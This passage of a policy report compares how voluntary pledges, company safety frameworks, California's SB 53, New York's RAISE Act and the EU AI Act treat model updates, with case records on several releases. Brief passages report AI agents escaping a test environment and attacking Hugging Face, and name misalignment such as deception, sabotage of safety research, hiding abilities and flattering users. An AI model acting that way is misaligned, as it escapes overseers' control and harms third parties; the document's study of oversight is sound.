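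These duties apply to the company and follow calendar dates, so releasing a model does not trigger any of them. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could release several models before its auditor reports on any. Only the roadmap comes with a promise to announce it. If a company says nothing about an auditor on 1 January, outsiders will not know whether it missed the deadline or hired one without announcing it.

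Mascellino and Duball name xAI as a signatory, while Stan names SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. Anyone checking a promise about Grok should find out which legal entity made it.

### OpenAI's framework

The general pledges leave most of the detail to each developer's safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version, dated 15 April 2025, and the system card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 still linked to that version. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, it sets a "High" threshold and a "Critical" threshold for more dangerous capabilities.

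OpenAI's framework applies to individual deployments. It covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards reports do not cover. Its examples include frontier models for external release and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it. It also covers incremental updates and distilled models if they show an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

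That last condition is hard for an outsider to check. An update with a small expected gain needs no new assessment, but a gain can only be called unexpected by comparison with an earlier estimate. OpenAI makes that estimate and need not publish it for a minor release, because its promise to publish results covers major deployments. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported in 2025 that OpenAI planned to release reports on capabilities and safeguards with each new model launch. It is unclear from this whether an update under an old name counts as a launch.

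The August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna are an example of how OpenAI reuses results. OpenAI gave both the same designations as the July versions: High for biology and chemistry, High for cybersecurity, and below High for self-improvement. It based the biology and chemistry designation on new tests. Both models crossed the warning level on three of the four tests for the High threshold, and neither did on either of the two Critical tests that OpenAI ran.

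OpenAI skipped a third Critical test, on predicting how well altered virus shells package their contents, and referred readers to the July version of Sol, which had scored 0.529 against a warning level of 0.600. The omission is easy to defend because OpenAI decides by majority and the other two tests were already below their warning levels. The third could not have changed the outcome, however the July and August models were related.

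OpenAI had a weaker reason for skipping the self-improvement tests. The August Sol performed similarly to the July version on general tests, which is good evidence only if those tests would reveal any gain in self-improvement ability. The argument would be stronger if outsiders knew how much training separated the two versions.

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI described the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for it. The *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may therefore be voluntary, so a reader should record which document each promise came from.

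### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The versions in force in 2025 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had fully assessed. A model met that test if it had either a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that also counts improvements in training methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

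Comparing each release with the last assessed model matters because small updates add up. Suppose a framework calls for new tests after a 10-point rise on some capability score, and a developer releases three updates that each add 4 points. If the developer compares each update with the one before, none of the updates triggers new tests, even though the third scores 12 points higher than the last model tested. An outsider therefore needs to know which checkpoint the developer used as its baseline.

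Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, put much of the reporting on a schedule. *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports, External Review* describes recurring Risk Reports, review by outside experts and a public safety roadmap. Anthropic committed to a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the risks from its models together. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must discuss how the new model changes that report's analysis, for instance in the system card. According to Anthropic (2026), the policy was last updated on 26 May, so that is the text to check for later releases.

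If a minor update to a Claude model has no separate risk assessment, Anthropic has not necessarily broken a promise. The researcher has to find the Risk Report that covers the period and see whether it includes the checkpoint. That can be difficult if the report uses the model family's name, or if Anthropic released the update after finishing the analysis.

Google DeepMind ties its assessments more closely to models. Version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, calls for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Google decides which changes are meaningful or material. It also decides whether Gemini 3.6 Flash is a new model or a later version of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which readers can't determine from the version numbers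 alone.

All three frameworks focus mainly on gains in dangerous capabilities. Retraining can make a model flatter its users more, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, or refuse requests less often, without making it more capable. Such a change would probably not trigger a new capability assessment under any of the frameworks, even if it were large and easy to measure.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives some of these promises legal force. Its effective date is 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the text.

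A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model. In symbols, for a model that a developer made in *k* stages after the original run:

*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub> + *C*<sub>1</sub> + … + *C*<sub>*k*</sub>,

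where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the computing in the original run and the other terms are the later stages that led to this version. A model can therefore start below the threshold and cross it through an update, without any change of name.

This definition has a gap for distilled models because the statute does not mention the computing used to train a teacher model. On a plain reading, a student model trained from scratch with 10<sup>25</sup> operations is not a frontier model, even if it learned most of the skills of a teacher trained with 100 times as many.

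The law applies to "frontier developers". A company is one only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model does not seem to qualify, although the result is still a frontier model. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

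The requirement applies when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Giving a checkpoint to METR for testing does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. For risk assessments of internal use, a large developer instead sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

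The developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, on or before the day of deployment. The report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework. The required contents do not include the snapshot's identifier, its parent model or what changed since the last version, so a complete report can still leave readers unable to tell which earlier models the release came from.

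The statute does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a framework that includes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. So two companies could make the same change to similar models, and only one might have to produce a report.

The law limits that discretion. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This would apply to a company that redefined "substantially modified" after an awkward release, if the new definition counted as a material change. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer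 made them reasonably and in good faith.

SB 53 requires developers to provide the same report for a substantially modified model as for a new one, but they do not have to justify the modification in it. They must justify material changes to the framework. Ristea and Mavroudis overstate the law when they summarise it as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of an AI system.

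The definitions of terms such as "frontier model" may change. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend updates, and it must consider, among other things, whether outsiders could verify that a model meets the definition. They generally cannot now, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment as a substantial overhaul that closely follows California's law, so summaries from 2025 may describe provisions that no longer exist.

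New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and the same trigger as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Their frameworks must also cover how they decide that a modification is substantial. As in California, the weakness is that developers make this decision themselves.

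Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, license, host or build applications on other people's models. Amazon, for example, would not be responsible for Claude's transparency report just because it hosts Claude. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a company that continues to train a model it downloaded, because that goes beyond building an application.

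### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Their providers must keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft.

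The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 contain the clearest rule on when two versions are the same model. They count a large pretraining run and any later training by the same provider, or on its behalf, as one model, whether that training happens before or after release and whatever the versions are called. Under this rule, OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were all one model if they started from the same pretraining run. But the January 2025 update had a later training data cutoff, and if it came from a new large run, the name GPT-4o covered two models.

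"Same model" therefore has a broader meaning in the EU than in most research. Two checkpoints with very different refusal rates can legally count as one model with one set of documents. The provider must still report the change, but does so by updating the existing documents instead of producing new ones.

The guidelines have a separate test for companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if it trained the modification with more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If it cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

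Cursor says that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 went into its base model, Kimi K2.5. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much compute as the base model, or about nine times the level at which the test makes a company a provider. The Decoder interprets the figure more narrowly, but its reading would lead to the same legal conclusion. Outsiders could do this calculation only because an employee had mentioned the proportion.

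Companies can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its Model Documentation Form asks for several facts about lineage:

- The model's unique identifier, the family it belongs to and the names of its public versions.
- Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash of the files or the web address of the service.
- The dates of its first release and its release in the EU.
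- The names and versions of any models that it modifies or fine-tunes, if someone had already put them on the market.

The last field comes closer than anything else in these texts to a duty to name a parent model. But a developer that fine-tunes an unreleased checkpoint has nothing to enter, and the wording does not clearly cover distillation. Regulators receive the form on request, and part of it is available to companies that build on the model. The Code encourages developers to publish the information but does not require them to.

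Signatories have to update the form for new versions of the same model and keep the old forms for ten years after the model's release. The regulator could use these forms to reconstruct a history that the public cannot see. xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, so it has not committed to the form. Meta did not sign the Code. Both companies still have to meet the Act's documentation rules.

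The Code's safety chapter also requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release. The provider must update the report if it has reason to think its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. When the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the provider must update the report before the change reaches the market. For a provider's most capable models, the Code also calls for an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

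The Code lets a provider skip certain steps, including independent external evaluation of the risk in question, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that has already been through the full process. The provider must also have good knowledge of the reference model. A company can usually claim such knowledge of its own earlier models, but may find it difficult to do so for another company's closed model.

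The AI Act defines "substantial modification" and uses the term mainly for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. It means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This concept is largely unrelated to the "substantially modified" frontier models in California and New York law, though the similar wording can mislead readers.

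### The texts side by side

| Text and date | Whom it binds | Unit | Trigger | What is due, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Signatories | Model | Significant new release beyond the frontier | Public report; no exact deadline |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signatories | Model or system | Deployment of frontier AI | Risk assessment before deployment; public framework by February 2025 |
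| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six signatories | Company | Calendar dates | Auditor, safety team and roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI | Deployment | Plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | Assessment before deployment; public results for major deployments |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0, February 2026 | Anthropic | Its models together | Time, or a significantly more capable model | Risk Report every three to six months; discussion of a much more capable model |
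| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Google | Model and its later versions | First external deployment, then meaningful gains in capability | Risk assessment |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Model or substantially modified version | Deployment to third parties | Public report by the time of deployment |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California |
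| EU AI Act and its Code, 2024 and 2025 | Model providers; Code signatories | Model, from its large pretraining run onwards | Release in the EU, or a change that undermines the safety argument | Documents on request; Model Report by release; update before a deliberate change reaches the market |

### One update under an old name

Suppose Heron Labs, an invented company, sells a model to the public as "Heron 3". On 2 November 2026 it replaces the snapshot heron-3-0814 with heron-3-1102 and points the alias heron-latest to the new one. The public name stays the same, and the release notes mention only "more helpful answers". Outsiders find that the model now refuses 55 per cent of dangerous chemistry requests, down from 80 per cent.

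Heron Labs has annual revenue of $2 billion and customers in California, New York and the EU. It signed the Seoul commitments and the EU Code but not the White House Accord. Its own framework calls for new tests after "a material increase in capability", and it uses the same phrase to define a substantial modification in California.

The accord does not apply because Heron Labs did not sign it. New York's law does not apply to this release because the law was not yet in force. If Heron 3 is as capable as the most advanced models, the Seoul commitments call for a risk assessment before deployment, but not for a public report on it.

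California's law depends on numbers that Heron Labs has never published. The original training run used 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Later training used another 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the August snapshot and 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> for the November one. There are two ways in which Heron Labs could have made the November snapshot:

| Parent of heron-3-1102 | Calculation, in units of 10<sup>25</sup> | Total | Frontier model? |
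|---|---|---|---|
| The August snapshot | 8 + 1.5 + 1 | 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Yes |
| The original base model | 8 + 1 | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | No |

A customer might not be able to tell whether the November snapshot is a child or a sibling of the August one. If it is a child, the update put Heron 3 over the threshold, so Heron Labs became a large frontier developer and owed a full transparency report by 2 November. If it is a sibling, the August training is not part of its history, and on the most natural reading no report was due.

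If the original run had already used 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Heron 3 would have been a frontier model before the update, and a report would be due only if the update was a substantial modification. Under Heron Labs' definition, that requires a gain in capability. A 25-point fall in refusals may not count, because the model may have had the same knowledge of chemistry in August but refused more requests for it.

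In the EU, the two snapshots count as one model because both come from the same pretraining run. That run used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. Heron Labs has to add the new version to its documentation. Whether it also had to update its Model Report before 2 November depends on the safety argument in that report. The fall in refusals probably undermined the argument if it relied on the model refusing dangerous requests, but the argument may still hold if it relied on a separate filter to block them. If heron-3-1102 had come from a new pretraining run, it would be a new model and Heron Labs would owe a new report, even if the name stayed the same.

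| Duty | Fact that decides it | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| California, report on a newly covered model | Computing used along the line of descent | Heron Labs |
| California, report on a modified version | Whether capability rose enough to meet the company's definition | Heron Labs; outsiders can test part of it |
| EU, new documents or updated ones | Whether both snapshots share a pretraining run | Heron Labs, and regulators if they ask |
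| EU, update to the Model Report | What the existing safety argument relies on | Heron Labs and the AI Office |
| The company's framework, new tests | Which checkpoint it last tested, and the gain since then | Heron Labs |
| Seoul commitments, risk assessment | Whether Heron 3 matches the most advanced models | Anyone with good benchmark results |
| White House Accord and New York's law | The list of signatories and the starting date | Anyone |

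An outsider can still state a useful conditional conclusion: "If heron-3-1102 descends from heron-3-0814 and the total exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California required a report by 2 November 2026." This gives Heron Labs a specific question to answer and gives the Attorney General, who can seek penalties, a reason to ask for the training records.

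## Judging whether a release met its commitments

A researcher who knows which commitments a release triggered can check each one against what the developer did. A written record, with one entry per commitment for each release, helps because companies revise their documents and often read their promises differently from their critics.

1. List every release in the period, including previews, new versions under old names and "pro" modes. Leaving one out settles a dispute before anyone has examined it.
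2. Attach the commitments that each release may have triggered, in the wording that was in force that day.
3. Save a dated copy of each framework, system card and announcement, and put a second copy in a public web archive so that other people can check the date.
4. Record the evidence for each commitment, with its source and date. A company's statement that it ran a test is weaker evidence than the results.
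5. Write down the developer's reading of the commitment and the critics' reading, and work out what follows from each.
6. Choose a verdict from the table below.
7. When new evidence appears, add a dated entry and leave the old one in place.

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Met | The developer did what it promised by the time it was due |
| Late | The developer did it afterwards |
| Unmet | The time has passed and the developer has not done it |
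| Disputed | The main facts are public, but two defensible readings lead to different verdicts |
| Impossible to tell | The fact that decides the matter is not public |

Clearer wording would resolve a "disputed" entry, while an "impossible to tell" entry needs more disclosure. If a commitment clearly doesn't apply, the researcher should leave it out of the verdicts and note why.

### A full record for Gemini 2.5 Pro

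Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, though it advertised the model as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental" |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 4 April | Google adds a paid preview to its API |
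| By 17 April | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| 6 May | Google replaces the preview with a new version |
| 17 June | Google releases the stable version |
| Late June | A longer report appears |
| 29 August | Fortune reports on an open letter from 60 British lawmakers, and Google replies |

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) describes three sets of promises that critics said Google broke by releasing the model without the card. In the White House commitments of 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on significant new models, covering safety evaluations, limitations, effects on society and the results of adversarial testing. A voluntary code that the G7 countries adopted that October also called for public reporting. At Seoul in 2024, Google promised to be open about its risk assessments and any part that governments or other outsiders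 played in them.

Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate", according to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google's reading of those commitments depended on the model being "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch in early April that the company released experimental models to get feedback and would publish the model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card before then. Google said that a more detailed technical report would follow with the final version, and that it would produce such a report "once per model family".

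Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the six pages "meager". They lacked details of red-teaming, such as attempts to get the model to give instructions for biological weapons. Bankston said Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have finished them and adopted a policy of holding back results until the full release. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had failed to test or failed to publish.

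In their letter, which the campaign group PauseAI published, the lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025), they asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name outside testers and the dates of their work. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, but it gave no dates.

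None of the promises sets a deadline, so calling a report late assumes that it was due on the day of release. That seems reasonable, since people need to know about a model's risks when they start using it, and Google's own plan also tied the report to a release, though a different one.

| Commitment | If the March version counts as a release | If only the June version counts |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on the model (White House) | Late: three weeks for a short card, about three months for a fuller report | Met, or late by up to two weeks |
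| Assess risks before deployment (Seoul) | Impossible to tell; Google said it had, but the card gave few results | Impossible to tell without the dates of the tests on the June version |
| Explain any role that outsiders had (Seoul) | Late: Google did not answer in April but named the UK institute in August | Late by about two months |

The definition of a release therefore changes only the first verdict. Under Google's reading, that verdict depends on the exact day in June when the longer report appeared. "Late June" is not precise enough, so a dated copy is worth saving. Primary documents also help catch errors in press coverage. Nolan's August article dates the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early, and describes the longer report as arriving "months after the full version was released", which is true only if the full version is the one from March.

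The critics' reading is better, because anyone could use the March version, Google was selling access to it within two weeks, and Google promoted the model to American college students before the stable version existed. The preview period lasted 84 days. A preview can also end without a stable release, as gemini-3-pro-preview did in March 2026, and a rule that applies only at general availability would never require a report on such a model, though Google did publish a card when that preview began. The recorded verdict should be "late", with a note that it would be "met" under Google's reading.

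Google's one strong point is that a preview may change before the final version, so a long report on it could soon be out of date. But such changes are also a reason to report on each version. The May preview tried to persuade simulated users of harmful ideas far more often than the June version, and a single report on the family could easily leave out the worse version. Bankston made a similar point about fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original model. OpenAI's card for the August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, which labels its results by month, shows that reporting on individual versions is practical.

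California's SB 53 would now make it harder to argue that a preview is not a deployment, because its definition of deployment excludes only access meant mainly for development or evaluation. Google could still say that a free experimental model exists to collect feedback, but that claim would be much less convincing for a paid preview.

### GPT-4.1 and the meaning of "frontier"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. Yet the company advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a card. That card listed some risks, all below the level at which OpenAI would have withheld the model. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that nobody outside the company could know whether GPT-4.1's risks had crossed that level.

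Under OpenAI's reading of the White House commitments, the frontier moves whenever a better model appears. OpenAI applied this reading generously, because o3 and o4-mini did not come out until two days after GPT-4.1. Critics read the frontier as fixed at the best models of July 2023, which fits the wording better. GPT-4.1 was well above that level.

A practical objection to OpenAI's argument is that a model can be weaker than o3 overall and still be better at a particular dangerous task, or refuse fewer requests. A benchmark ranking can't rule this out, but it does make it less likely that GPT-4.1 introduced a danger that o3 did not, and OpenAI published a full system card for o3 the same week.

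A month later, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT and published the results of its standard safety tests on a new website, the Safety Evaluations Hub. These tests covered areas such as disallowed content, jailbreaks and factual errors, but did not include the dangerous capability tests that fill much of a system card. For the White House commitment, the entry for GPT-4.1 should read "disputed", with "partly met in May 2025" under the critics' reading. Outsiders can run their own capability tests through OpenAI's standard API until 14 January 2027, when OpenAI plans to shut the model down.

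SB 53 avoids this particular dispute, because a developer can't get a model below the law's computing threshold by releasing a better one.

### "Pro" modes and the proxy argument

OpenAI's "pro" models raise a different problem because the company says they have the same weights as the standard versions. A pro mode uses more computing power on each answer, for example by working through a problem several times in parallel and combining or choosing among the results. When OpenAI released o3-pro in June 2025, it referred readers to the system card for o3.

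OpenAI explained its reasoning more fully in the GPT-5 system card that August. The pro version was GPT-5 Thinking with a setting for parallel computation, so OpenAI treated the existing results as "strong proxies" and did not repeat most of its safety tests. The argument is that a dangerous-capability test should already show what a determined user could get out of the weights, including by running them many times. If the weights pass with enough margin, an official product that runs them many times should also be safe.

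According to the same card, OpenAI made an exception for biology and tested the pro version, because parallel computation can raise some scores and GPT-5 Thinking was already close to the High threshold. OpenAI in effect accepted that its proxy becomes unreliable near a threshold.

Allowing several attempts at a task can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose a model solves a hard task on 10 per cent of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the system always recognises a correct solution. With 12 attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>12</sup>, or 72 per cent. Real systems gain less because attempts tend to fail for the same reasons and the system may choose a wrong answer.

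How good the proxy is therefore depends on how the original test counted success. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the chance of solving a hacking challenge within 12 attempts, based on 16 runs of each challenge. That figure already allows for much of what a pro mode could add. For a test on flaws in web applications, the card reports the success rate of single attempts, which would be a much weaker guide to how a pro mode would perform.

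Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, objected to the lack of a system card for o3-pro, arguing that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". He thought that if OpenAI had skipped an assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's scores alongside the others, since they were presumably different.

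The argument came up again in 2026, when critics complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Pro, its strongest product, without separate safety results. After others pointed out the passage in the GPT-5 card, the critics corrected their post and conceded that "system" was probably a better word than "model" for what had not been tested. They kept their recommendations because outsiders still could not tell whether GPT-5.4 Pro was close enough to a threshold to need the kind of test GPT-5 pro had received.

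OpenAI's framework supports part of each position. It applies to deployments, so a pro mode is not exempt just because it has the same weights as its parent model, but the mode needs a new assessment only if it could plausibly reach a new threshold. By February 2026 OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology, so a pro mode of one of those models could not newly cross that threshold. New tests would matter mainly for the Critical thresholds and for areas still below High, such as AI self-improvement.

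| Release | OpenAI's evidence | Verdict on the duty to assess |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro | A statement that the underlying model is the same as o3 | Impossible to tell |
| GPT-5 pro | The proxy argument, plus separate biology tests | Met for biology; disputed for the rest |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Documents that imply the same argument | Impossible to tell |

Outsiders can gather some evidence by asking the ordinary model the same question many times, having another model choose the best answer, and measuring how much the score rises. This only approximates OpenAI's method, partly because the API hides the model's full reasoning. A large rise would still be a good reason to ask OpenAI for results on the pro version.

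### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report at all. More than a week later the company had not answered questions about whether one existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

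Hendrycks and Marks both had some interest in the matter. Their statements are compatible, since Hendrycks addressed the Seoul promise to assess risks before deployment, while Marks asked for evidence that outsiders could examine. The entry for the assessment on 17 July would therefore have been "impossible to tell".

xAI's duty to publish a report was less clear than the criticism suggested. The company never signed the White House commitments, which come closest to promising a report with each release. It did sign the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to "publicly report" what their models can do and to be open about their risk assessments, but these set no deadline. Marks referred to "industry best practices", and xAI had clearly fallen short of that standard. A record of commitments has to distinguish breaking a promise from failing to do what competitors do.

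xAI published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch, with results from tests for dangerous capabilities. Under the assumption used for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a report is due on the day of release, the publication entry changes from "unmet" to "late". If the Seoul text allows any date, the entry is "met". The card does less to settle whether xAI assessed the risks in time, because results published in August don't show that the tests took place before 9 July.

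The card may also describe a somewhat different system from the one people used at launch. In July, users found that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions, and xAI changed the model's prompts in response. A researcher should therefore list the August results under the August configuration and leave the July entry without test results.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first SB 53 complaint

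Under SB 53, a large developer that violates its own framework can face a civil penalty. Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026) reproduces the penalty clause, which also covers missing documents, unreported incidents and false statements.

The first prominent allegation came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this designation required safeguards against misalignment, in which a model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) gives both sides.

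| Point in dispute | OpenAI | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| When the framework requires the safeguards | When High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | When a model is High in cybersecurity |
| Whether the model has long-range autonomy | No, judging by proxy tests and internal experts | OpenAI can't be sure, and an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks of autonomous work |
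| Whether OpenAI could clarify the rule in the system card | Yes, because the framework was ambiguous | No, it should have done so before the release |

The critics read the framework as requiring misalignment safeguards for any model that OpenAI treats as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI reads it as requiring them only if such a model can also work on its own over long periods. OpenAI says it treats the released model as High, and its defence was that it did not need the safeguards. If the safeguards were indeed missing, the release broke the rule as the critics read it, regardless of the model's autonomy. It broke the rule as OpenAI reads it only if the model can work on its own over long periods. Better autonomy tests would therefore settle the case only if OpenAI is right about the wording.

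Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. In its card, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High cyber threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. The company also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, yet it relied on proxies to conclude that the model fell short. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, the safeguards would probably have been required even under its own reading of the documents.

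This does not prove a violation, because a framework can legitimately call for more caution about one capability than another, and OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement on autonomy. The right verdict is "disputed". It is also unclear which document the law required OpenAI to follow that day, since OpenAI did not introduce its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with SB 53, until May. If the sentence in the system card amounted to a material change to the binding framework, OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a new version with a justification.

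The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because a company can write whatever plan it likes and change it, and the law only requires the company to follow the plan and be honest about it.

### Lawsuits under other laws

California did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over a different matter. In July, agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson,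 2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of other incidents.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The unfair competition law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 may still come up in the case. But SB 53 fits these events poorly. OpenAI had not deployed the experimental models to third parties, so it did not owe a transparency report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting incidents. A record of release commitments should list the lawsuit as evidence about OpenAI's honesty and monitoring, not as a finding that any release broke SB 53.

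Private groups have also sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other organisations joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX and seeks court orders under that law. The groups could not have sought SB 53's penalties, which only the Attorney General can seek.

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable. It describes SB 53 as a way to trust companies to manage their own risks while giving government bodies the power to check them, but it also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.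 The GPT-5.3-Codex case fits ARI's prediction so far, because a private group compared two public documents and a reporter put the group's complaint to the company.

### Compliance scores and trackers

Several groups turn records like these into scores. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, wrote a scoring guide for the eight commitments and applied it to the public conduct of all 16 companies that had signed by then. The average score was about 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

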